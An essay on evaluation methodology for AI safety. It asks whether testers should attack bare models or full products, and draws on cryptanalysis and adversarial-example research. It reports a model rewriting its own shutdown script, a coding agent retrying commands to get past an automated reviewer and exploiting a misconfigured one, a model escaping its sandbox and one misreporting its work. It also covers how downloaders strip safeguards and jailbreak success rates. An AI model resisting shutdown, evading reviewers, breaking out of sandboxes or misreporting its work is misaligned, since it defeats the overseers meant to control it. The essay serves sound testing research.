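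A test by Concordia AI about a week earlier illustrates why the two approvals need to be separate. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's safeguards on and 40% with them off. The 40% figure is the relevant one for somebody who downloads the weights. But even without the server's filters, the model still has the refusals that DeepSeek trained into it, and a downloader can remove those too. A test without filters is therefore still milder than what OpenAI did to gpt-oss.

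The same problem arises with models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. Their developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data, but *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can quickly recover the excluded knowledge in some cases.

### When the attacker has the weights

With open models, attackers can work with the stripped-down version, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions without safeguards are already available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so many attackers don't have to remove the trained refusals themselves. The developer can't recall the weights or ban the user.

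Without a filter, every prompt that gets past the model's refusals succeeds. The attacker can then retrain the model to answer prompts that the original would have refused. Testing the released model without its filters therefore doesn't exaggerate the danger and may well understate it. Only tests that use fine-tuning or similar methods come close to the actual threat.

Someone who steals the weights is in the same position, even if the developer has only ever offered the model as a service. Attacking the model can provide evidence of how dangerous it would be once stripped of its safeguards and retrained, but a developer who wants to include theft in a safety argument also needs evidence from elsewhere about how likely anyone is to steal it.

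Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that this exposes closed models to the same danger as open ones. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. But the provider can inspect the training data and keep its filters around the modified model, so the danger isn't quite the same. The realistic test is to fine-tune through the service's own interface, with those checks in place.

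### When the attacker can only send prompts

When a model is hosted, customers can't fine-tune it and its weights haven't been stolen, a test that tampers with the model is cautious because it gives testers more access than attackers would have. If a developer removes the refusals, trains the model hard on a dangerous task and still can't get it to perform well, customers are unlikely to manage it with prompts, provided that the test included the tools customers have. If the tampered model does perform well, safety depends on the refusals and other safeguards, and the developer still has to find out how well those work.

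A fair objection to such tests is that a system can fail them even if no attacker could get the access they assume. Casper and colleagues themselves state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so if failing a tampering test ruled out deployment, no developer could offer a model with dangerous knowledge, however well it protected the service. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge that the model lacked. That is a fair test of an open model, because an attacker could do the same, but it can exaggerate what a customer could get from a hosted model.

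Che and colleagues answer that testers can't directly test an attack they haven't foreseen. Known prompts alone are a poor guide to such attacks, as McKenzie and colleagues showed by attacking their filtered chatbot. Tampering can reveal that an ability is still in the model before anyone has found the prompt that brings it out.

This is a good reason to run the tests, but their results aren't the service's failure rates, because those rates also depend on the filters and monitoring.

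How far testers should go depends on whom they are worried about. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars because anyone, including a well-funded group, could download gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes profiling possible attackers before an open release, which would make that choice more explicit. For a hosted service, milder tampering may be more informative than the most powerful kinds. Heavy fine-tuning can't help a developer choose between models if it defeats all of them. But deleting a few weights or training on Wikipedia text gave Che and colleagues some indication of which models would hold up better against new prompts.

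## Weakened versions as a first step towards attacking the full system

A tester can also weaken a system to make a fault easier to find, then restore the full system and check whether the fault still causes a failure. The Go researchers did this by training their cyclic adversary against weak versions of KataGo before strong ones. Cryptographers have worked this way for decades, so they have been able to see which partial attacks were followed by full ones.

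### Rounds and compression functions

A *cipher* uses a secret key to scramble data so that only someone with the key can read it. Many ciphers repeat one fairly simple operation, called a *round*. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and the version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and combines the result with data derived from the key.

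A reduced-round attack targets a version of a cipher with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says such attacks are worth studying because the technique might later extend to the full cipher, and because solving the easier problem helps researchers estimate how secure the full cipher is.

A *hash function* turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, 128 bits for MD5 and 160 for SHA-1. Digital signature software usually signs this hash instead of the message. If two messages have the same hash, which is called a *collision*, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible messages than hashes, but nobody should be able to find one.

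MD5 and SHA-1 cut the message into blocks of 512 bits. A *compression function* h then combines each block m with a running value c:

cᵢ₊₁ = h(cᵢ, mᵢ₊₁).

The standard fixes the starting value c₀, and the last running value is the hash. An attacker has to start from c₀ when attacking the full hash function, but can choose any starting value when attacking the compression function alone.

A collision in the full function always contains a collision in h. If two different messages have the same hash, we can find the collision in h by working backwards from the last block. If the inputs to the last use of h differ, they are a collision in h. If they are identical, the running values before that block also match, and the same reasoning applies one block earlier. The messages differ somewhere, so we must eventually reach a collision in h. (The last block includes the message's length, which covers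 messages of different lengths.) So if nobody can find collisions in h, nobody can find them in the full function.

A collision in h doesn't necessarily give a collision in the full hash function, because it may require a starting value that no real message produces. Similarly, a prompt that works on a chatbot without its filter may fail when the filter is in place.

### MD5 and SHA-1

In May 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin published a collision in MD5's compression function, consisting of one starting value and two different blocks. Visser (1996) confirmed it in *MD5 collisions*, a post to an online discussion group. To reproduce the collision, Visser had to replace the four standard starting constants in the MD5 program with Dobbertin's.

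One person in the group doubted that this mattered, because the two blocks differed in only one bit. Others answered that changing one bit can turn a promise to pay $2 million into a promise to pay $3 million. Another participant, who had corresponded with Dobbertin, reported that after ten hours of preparation the method could produce a new collision every 15 minutes, each with its own starting value.

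That was still far from an attack on the full function. An attacker could try ordinary first blocks until one led to a starting value with a known collision, but a match would take, for example, about 2⁶⁴ such starting values and 2⁶⁴ first blocks. Among 2⁶⁴ ordinary messages, two already have a good chance of sharing a hash, so Dobbertin's collisions would have gained the attacker nothing. Attacking the full function required a new idea, not just more computing power.

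Robshaw (1996), in *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5*, nevertheless advised against using MD5 in new products that needed resistance to collisions. Robshaw worked at RSA Laboratories, part of the company for which MD5 was designed. He warned that full collisions might come soon, and suggested replacing MD5 in existing products as part of normal updates. He also said that the attack did not threaten existing signatures, because forging one means finding a second message that matches a given hash, which is much harder than finding any two messages that match. Nor did it threaten stored password hashes, whose security doesn't depend on resistance to collisions.

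A team led by Xiaoyun Wang found collisions for the full MD5 eight years later, in 2004. The team presented its method as a new kind of attack, so Dobbertin's result may have been more useful as a warning than as a first step towards breaking MD5. Many products still used MD5, and in 2008 researchers used a more powerful type of collision to forge a certificate authority, which in principle let them impersonate any secure website.

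With SHA-1, the partial attack contributed directly to the full one. In 2005 Wang's team described an attack on the full function, but it needed about 6 × 10²⁰ evaluations of the compression function, too many to carry out. Other researchers found real collisions for versions with 64, 70, 73 and then 75 of SHA-1's 80 steps. In October 2015, *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, reported a collision in the compression function with all 80 steps. The collision used two slightly different starting values, which the full function does not allow. The search took about ten days on 64 graphics processors.

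Nobody knew a general way to turn such a collision into a full one, but the work showed how fast graphics processors could run this kind of attack. Stevens and colleagues used that speed to estimate that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing. An influential earlier forecast had put the cost at about $700,000 for 2015. An industry association had planned a vote on whether to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016, but withdrew the ballot after the researchers recommended against the extension.

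Researchers produced the full collision in 2017, using the same graphics-processor software and a theoretical attack from 2013. It took about 10¹⁹ evaluations, roughly 50 times as many as the partial attack and four times the 2013 estimate. They used it to make two PDF files with different contents and the same hash.

### Seven of AES's ten rounds

Trying every key of 128-bit AES takes up to 2¹²⁸ encryptions. A 2010 attack on seven of its rounds took the equivalent of 2¹¹⁶ encryptions, and a 2013 attack cut this to 2⁹⁹. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini, July 2026) describes an attack that is 200 to 800 times faster still. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, discovered this attack almost entirely by itself.

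The new attack still needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. A machine that encrypted a billion billion blocks a second would take more than a million years to supply them. The cryptographer Jon Callas made the same point on a mailing list. He also noted in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* (Callas, 2026) that analysing reduced-round versions is normal. The best known attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key.

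| Algorithm | Attack on a weakened version | Attack on the full algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| MD4 | Last two of three rounds, 1991 | Practical collisions, 1996 |
| MD5 | Compression function, 1996 | Practical collisions, 2004 |
| SHA-1 | Compression function, 2015 | One collision at great expense, 2017 |
| AES-128 | Seven of ten rounds, by 2010; faster in 2013 and 2026, but still impractical | None that is practical |

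Three in four of the partial attacks in this table led to full ones, but the sample is too skewed to give a general rate. MD5 and SHA-1 both borrow heavily from MD4, so their failures are closely related. They are also famous partly because they failed. Anthropic's model has found practical attacks on 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA and on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, and neither attack affects the full cipher.

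The usual conclusion from a reduced-round attack on a cipher is about its *safety margin*, the number of rounds beyond those that attackers can defeat. Leaving aside attacks that barely beat trying every key, the margin for AES-128 is still three rounds after the 2026 result, because the new attack made seven rounds easier to break but did not reach an eighth. For a hash function, a collision in the compression function removes the proof that the full function is secure. Either conclusion can be a good reason to start replacing a product, though neither means that the product is broken.

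Failed attacks are also evidence about the full system. *New Security Proofs and Complexity Records for Advanced Encryption Standard* says that confidence in AES comes from decades of attacks on reduced-round versions, since the existing proofs cover only certain kinds of attack. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggests that the more significant result may be that the model found nothing stronger than its seven-round attack. How much such a failure shows depends on the effort behind it. The model produced about a billion tokens, but at first it would not work on the problem because it judged progress impossible. Stopping the test at that point would have revealed nothing about AES.

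Weakened versions also help researchers check that an attack works as described. Nobody can run the seven-round attack, so Nasr and Carlini ran it on a miniature AES with a 24-bit block. Trying every key takes much less computation at that size, so the test doesn't show how dangerous the attack is. It did confirm that the parts of the attack work together.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI systems. The rounds of a cipher are nearly identical, so the number of rounds an attack defeats is a meaningful measure of progress. A chatbot's filter and its account monitoring do different jobs, so defeating one doesn't mean an attack is halfway to defeating both.

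### Defences that block the search and leave the fault

A full cipher is harder to break than its weakened versions, but researchers studying image classifiers in the late 2010s found that a full system can look secure only because one of its parts interferes with the tester's method.

An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give it the wrong label. Testers with full access usually find one with the *gradient*, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Starting from the original image x₀, they repeat the step

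xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α × gₖ),

where gₖ is the gradient scaled to a standard size, α is the size of the step, and Proj brings the image back within the permitted amount of change. After many such steps, an undefended classifier will usually give the wrong label.

Suppose a developer adds a part that rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest ten. Raising a pixel from 101 to 102 has no effect because the network receives 100 either way, so the gradient is zero and a search that follows it never changes the image. But if the pixel is raised to 106, the network receives 110. If the attacker is allowed to change each pixel by up to 8, there may be as many successful adversarial examples as before, yet the tester reports an attack success rate of 0%.

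Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can obfuscate gradients. It can include a step like rounding, for which the gradient doesn't exist or is wrong. It can change the image at random, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time. Or it can pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient becomes too small or too large to be useful.

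Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. All nine claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven depended on obstructing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defence's inventors had set for attackers. Under attack, the six classifiers labelled at most 9% of images correctly, and the seventh labelled 55% correctly. These figures exclude *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, although some of the inventors also proposed adding it. One of the two remaining defences used adversarial training alone and did not obstruct the gradient. Its classifier still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack.

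### Removing a part only for the search

To get past a part like the rounding step, Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the complete classifier, rounding included, but calculated the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. This makes the gradient's direction slightly wrong, so the search takes more steps, but the errors are usually small enough for it to succeed. They counted an attack as successful only if the complete classifier gave the wrong label.

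They also tried using the smooth substitute throughout the search, which is much closer to attacking a stripped-down version. Against one defence this didn't work at all, and against another it was many times less effective. The adversarial examples it produced were suited to the classifier with the substitute in place, not the one actually in use. For defences that change the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

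A tester can often notice that something is obstructing the search, because the results are impossible for a search that works properly. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- an attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many
- an attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses
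- permitting larger changes to the image doesn't raise the success rate
- the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes

An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a cat with a dog, so the attack should succeed against every classifier. If it doesn't succeed every time, the attack is flawed.

Some researchers later treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against this because the list doesn't cover every way a defence can obstruct the gradient. Athalye and colleagues had said so when they published the list. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that it is hard to tell whether a defence has removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find.

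### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 nearly all inventors of such defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and got round all of them. In most cases, the attacks left the classifier no better than one without the defence. The inventors of 12 of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the inventors of the other did not reply.

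Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the search to maximise a quantity that didn't match success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Adding a defence to adversarial training often made the classifier less robust than adversarial training alone, because training on weak attacks didn't prepare it for stronger ones.

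They recommend attacking the full defence, or something close to it, and including every component in the search if possible. They also recommend finding the one or two components that matter and concentrating on those, because a complicated defence often fails once these fail. A tester can follow both recommendations by using the isolated component to design a simpler attack and then testing that attack on the full defence.

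Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. This finding is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of attacks. It is less convincing as evidence against automation by AI agents that can study each defence separately, as Mythos Preview did with AES.

Image classifiers still lack a fully satisfactory defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says it is expensive for large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of attack that weren't used in training. Some other defences have a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only the smallest of the changes that a person would fail to notice. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a similar weakness in defences for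 language models, where adaptive attacks defeated most of those they tested.

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) concludes that developers should combine protective measures at several levels, because an adaptive attacker might defeat any single published defence. But a combination can also obstruct a tester's search for attacks in more ways than a single defence can, so a low success rate against it needs the same scrutiny.

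### Restoring the parts and repeating the attack

Once an attack works on a weakened version, the tester should restore the missing parts and run it again. If the attack still succeeds, the full system has the fault, regardless of how the tester found it. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack defeats a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. An outsider without the weakened version may be less likely to discover the attack, but can use it once somebody publishes it.

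A failed repeat is harder to interpret. It shows only that this form of the attack did not beat the restored system. If the system behaves randomly, a few failed attempts may not even show that.

An attack on part of the hash function MD2 failed to extend to the full function because of one other part, the checksum. Researchers found collisions in MD2's compression function that worked even with the standard starting value. But MD2 also calculates a checksum, a short value, from the whole message and processes it as a final block. Two colliding messages will probably have different checksums, which would make their full hashes differ too. To break the full function this way, an attacker would have to find two messages that collide and also have matching checksums. Robshaw saw no easy way to do that, but still advised against MD2 for new uses that required collision resistance, because the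 attack had come so close.

When the cause isn't known, the tester can restore the parts one at a time to see which one stops the attack, then redesign the attack with that part in mind. If the part corrects the fault, even a well-designed attack should keep failing. If it only obstructs the search for an attack, the attack may work again once the tester leaves that part out of the search calculation. The passing attack on KataGo recovered in a similar way at eight visits, once the adversary took KataGo's own search into account.

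The tester also needs evidence that the method could have found a fault in the restored system. For an image classifier, the tester can get this evidence by removing the limit on how much the attack may change the image, because a working attack must then succeed. For most other systems, no attack is guaranteed to succeed, but the tester could add a known fault to a complete test copy and check that the method finds it.

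## How developers and outside testers choose what to test and report

To restore a missing part and repeat an attack, a tester must be able to run the system with and without that part. Usually only the developer or an outside tester with special access can do that. Most of what the public knows about how much a commercial filter or system prompt contributes therefore comes from developers' own reports and from the few outsiders they give access to.

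### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

In 2025 DeepSeek tested its reasoning model R1 alone and with what the company calls a risk control system. This system checks each query against a list of keywords. If the query matches, another model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the conversation and a set of safety rules and decides whether to retract the conversation.

The test had 1,120 questions on subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o sorted the responses into unsafe answers, safe answers and refusals. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks picked at random from 2,232 templates and attached to the questions. It did the same for V3.

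| Model and questions | Unsafe, model alone | Unsafe, with risk control | Refused, model alone | Refused, with risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, plain | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| R1, jailbreak | 85.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| V3, plain | 17.6% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| V3, jailbreak | 36.4% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

Compared with plain questions, the jailbreaks made R1 alone far more dangerous but made R1 with risk control slightly safer, presumably because the jailbreak templates made the requests easier for the filter to recognise. A tester with only the bare model would have been wrong about how safe the hosted service was, and even about whether jailbreaks help an attacker.

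The 85.9% figure still applies to anyone who downloads R1's weights and runs them without the filter. DeepSeek advises companies that build services on R1 to add a similar filter.

The 4.3% is weaker evidence about the hosted service than it looks, because the templates were a fixed collection and nothing suggests that anyone wrote them with this filter in mind. The filter's design is also a reason to expect an adaptive attack to succeed more often. V3 reviews a conversation only if the query matches a keyword, so it can't stop a harmful conversation whose query matches none, however well it judges the conversations it does review.

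On plain questions, the share of unsafe answers from R1 fell by 16.7 percentage points while refusals rose by 21.7 points. The other 5 points must have come from safe answers, so the filter also deprived users of some replies that the judge considered acceptable. V3's share of safe answers also fell by 5 points.

DeepSeek compared these results with those of four other models. Under jailbreak, R1 without risk control had the highest unsafe rate, but with risk control its rate was lower than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.2%), o1 (12.1%), GPT-4o (30.4%) and Qwen2.5 (29.7%). The comparison is uneven because it mixes models with products. Qwen2.5 is an open model with no filter of its own, while DeepSeek could only guess from o1's many refusals that OpenAI had put strict controls around it.

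On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 scored 35.0% for safety on its own and 89.3% with risk control. When DeepSeek scored R1 with its written reasoning hidden, those scores rose to 58.0% and 96.3%. What the user sees is therefore also part of the system, and in this test hiding the reasoning raised the score of the model alone by 23 points. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's low score to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so the 35.0% shouldn't be read as a measure of dangerous help.

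### Claude and injected instructions

Anthropic has published prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 by type of product, number of attempts, and whether extra safeguards were on. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

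Based on these figures, the safeguards helped, but an attacker who can try 200 times would still usually succeed. The two percentages also match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If Anthropic used 14 scenarios, the whole measured benefit comes from three of them.

Attacks on the same weights never succeeded in the coding setting but succeeded more than three-quarters of the time in another. The results depend heavily on the product around the model, so a company that runs Opus 4.6 on people's desktops can't treat the coding result as evidence that its product is safe.

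A newer model made a larger difference than the safeguards did. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, reports a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview in computer use, about a fortieth of Opus 4.6's. In a browser test without safeguards, one attack in 148 succeeded. That is a good result, though the true rate could still be above 3%. Repeating the test with safeguards would show little about what they add, because even a perfect safeguard could only prevent that one success. To measure what a safeguard adds to a robust model, testers need attacks that succeed against the model alone.

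### Which parts OpenAI leaves out

Many of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the model without the rest of the product. OpenAI ran its benchmark of difficult conversations without system-level safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour was good enough. In the jailbreak tests, it attacked the model directly, and it notes that the results measure only one layer of protection. When it tested whether the model deceives users, OpenAI left out the standing instructions that discourage deception in its own products, but it kept the protections for teenagers on in the tests for users under 18.

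OpenAI ran one set of tests on agents with and without a *confirmation policy*, which is instructions about when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. The agents worked in imitation workplaces with email, project management and sales software, where ambiguous instructions made it easy to do something the user hadn't authorised. Ordinary users get the version with the policy.

| Model | Unintended harmful outcomes, no policy | With policy |
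|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for each of the older models but cut Astra's by only about an eighth. Astra had presumably already learned most of the policy's requirements in training. A tester who measured the policy's effect on Sol and assumed it would be the same for Astra would have greatly overestimated it.

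Leaving out the policy also exaggerates how much safer the new product is. Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. In the deception tests, Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra. That ratio may also be exaggerated, because OpenAI measured it without the instructions that customers' agents have.

Prompt-injection success rates depend on how attempts are counted, as two results for Astra show. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks that reached it through outside content, so 0.21% succeeded. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, used 1,810 selected attacks on a version with safeguards on and estimated a success rate of 8.5%. Gray Swan's figure is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and 15 independent attempts at 0.21% each would already give about 3%. The attacks were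 also different, so the higher figure doesn't show that the safeguards made Astra more vulnerable.

Sol's figure in the Gray Swan test was 27.0%. The test used the same attacks and counting method for both models, so the fall to 8.5% is good evidence of an improvement.

Developers also choose which reasoning setting to test. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting that customers use, because that covers the great majority of use. It runs capability tests at the highest setting to get an upper bound. Testing safety at the lowest setting is suitable for estimating what ordinary users will encounter, but not what an attacker could achieve. The capability result is not a strict upper bound either, since better tools or prompts might raise the score further.

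### When the model works against another part

Some failures appear only when a tester keeps two parts together. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands and can block them. In one test, OpenAI started each run just after Auto-review had refused a command, then watched what the agent did next. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited gaps in a reviewer that the testers had deliberately misconfigured.

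Testing the reviewer on a fixed list of commands would not reveal this, because the list stays the same when a command is blocked. Testing the agent alone would not reveal it either. The set arithmetic for filters assumes that the part behind the filter produces its reply and stops, but an agent that gets a refusal can try something else. When it does, it takes over some of the work of finding a way past the filter that an attacker would otherwise have to do.

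Anthropic reports a related incident in which an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its *sandbox* (the enclosure meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The partner could find the problem only because the test included a real sandbox.

A developer can also replay real work to test more realistically how a model behaves alongside the other parts of the system. OpenAI simulated Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex and counted about 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than with Sol. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, because customers' tasks differ from its employees'.

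### A weakness that the full product concealed

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, got access to them three weeks before the model's public release in November. One version had its biological classifiers switched off but kept its trained refusals. A "railfree" version had neither, and others had all the safeguards that customers would get.

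In one test, the models were asked to help an agent get past the screening that companies use to detect orders for dangerous DNA. The table gives the share of requests each version refused.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request even without classifiers. The new model no longer did, and nobody could have noticed this from the finished product, which refused every request both before and after the repair. SecureBio reported the problem four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied the updated version a week later.

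The early result meant that the classifiers were almost all that kept customers from getting this help. SecureBio points out that someone might get past them with a jailbreak, and that OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. The trained refusals would then be the remaining protection, and the model had almost stopped refusing on this task.

The 2.1% somewhat overstates the weakness, because the model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. SecureBio considers this only a partial protection, since the advice might also work on a dangerous sequence. OpenAI made the repair after learning of the failure on this benchmark, so the updated version's 100% could reflect either a general improvement or one that mostly covers requests of this kind. New requests on the same subject would be a better check.

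The 100% for the production versions, like Fable 5's result on hacking tasks, shows what the classifiers cover but not how well they resist attack.

SecureBio also tested the model's knowledge of practical virology. The version without classifiers scored about 61%, against 21.6% for experts. This score excludes questions the model refused, and SecureBio states that it does not measure the help available to users when production safeguards are in place. The railfree version gives more direct evidence of ability, for the same reasons that helpful-only models generally do.

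In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews system cards in detail, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing a regression in their resistance to jailbreaks. A stricter boundary can make up for weaker resistance, but it may also lead the models to refuse some legitimate requests. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting the problem plainly and describes it as partly mitigated.

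### Results carried over from one version to another

Developers can't repeat every test on every version. Anthropic measured alignment on Mythos 5 and said at the launch that it expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model is the same. It also applied its findings on attacks against agents to Fable 5 "by extension".

The inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, but less secure for tasks that Fable 5 diverts to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, and results from Mythos 5 don't describe the model that did them.

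How much diversion matters depends on what the test measured. Anthropic found similar levels of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, so diverting a task from one to the other should change little in that respect. But Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, so an attacker who could get a task diverted to Opus 4.8 might face a weaker defence, at least against prompt injection.

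Diversion complicates measurements of ability too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th. The article argues that neither score settles how capable Fable 5 is, because the public can't use the version without classifiers. Still, the lower score is relevant to a chemist deciding whether to subscribe, and the higher one is relevant to anyone worried about what someone could do with stolen weights.

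Tests of Mythos 5 showed room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai while it worked on the training of future models. A business that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume its users have the same protection.

### What governments test and ask for

The UK's AI Security Institute tests both products and parts. It briefly attempted a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, a hosted product with classifiers. For Che and colleagues' study, it contributed a private attack on downloadable Llama models with no service around them. The first attack gives some evidence of a customer's chances of success, and the second of what an attacker could do with their own copy of a model. OpenAI also lists the institute's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra's alignment and monitorability, meaning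 how well someone watching the model can detect misbehaviour.

The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. It works with many kinds of AI system, but testers have to supply the test questions and write the code for anything unusual, so they still choose whether to test the model or the product.

Official definitions have also left that choice open. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition didn't specify which safeguards should be on, what access testers should have or how they should report their findings.

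The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code for companies that provide models. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, but it asks their providers to consider more than the model itself. They should consider, as far as they can foresee it, the system and software into which others may build the model, and test with tools and surrounding software comparable to those in expected use. If a company expects people to use its model as an agent, a score from the bare model in a chat window would be a poor way to meet that request.

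### The criticism that testers concentrate on the model

In their red-teaming roadmap, Wang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, mainly criticise research papers, arguing that the many submitted to conferences do not, taken together, address the right problems. They recommend that researchers test against a particular product's safety specification before abstract ethical principles, and imitate what real attackers might do. They also recommend studying the deployed system, which has defences that the network alone lacks, such as the company's ability to detect and ban malicious users.

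Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming should begin before a system is built. When a company first considers a system, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At the design stage, it would look for unexpected ways the components might interact. The researchers also want lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where the system will be used to take part, because technical staff are best placed to find faults in the model but may miss other problems.

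Reviewing a system's design would probably catch mistakes that no jailbreak test can, such as giving an agent access to payments it doesn't need. But it can't replace measurement, because a review may identify a dangerous combination of parts without showing how often it fails, and two red teams may reach different conclusions about the same design.

A third complaint, made by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, is that the practice is vaguely defined. They examined six public exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to publish. The organisers released specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases. Some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever subject most easily produced a harmful reply. The number of successful attacks in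 such an exercise therefore reflects how easy the attacks are, and a subject with no successful attacks may be one that nobody tried.

Feffer and colleagues warn that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". They still see value in it as one method among several.

### The case for testing the model anyway

Tests of the model are cheap and easy to repeat, partly because of the software available. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which can run tests directly. Some are benchmarks that send thousands of ready-made prompts and calculate a success rate. They take little effort and give comparable results each time, but most can't hold a conversation with the target or adapt to a new defence. Others are frameworks that testers with the necessary programming skills can adapt to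 a complete product.

A careful result from a fixed test of the model also remains true when the product changes, as long as the weights stay the same. The classifiers around a model may change from week to week, so a result for last month's product may not describe this month's. The developer can use the result for the model again when deciding whether to relax a filter or offer the model to trusted users. However, that result needs another step before it supports a claim about any one product.

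SecureBio's finding is a stronger reason to test layers separately than cost is. A test of the whole product would have shown no change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the DNA task, and the developer would have released a system with one working layer while believing it had two. Testing each layer is the only way for a company that relies on several to notice that one has failed while the others still work.

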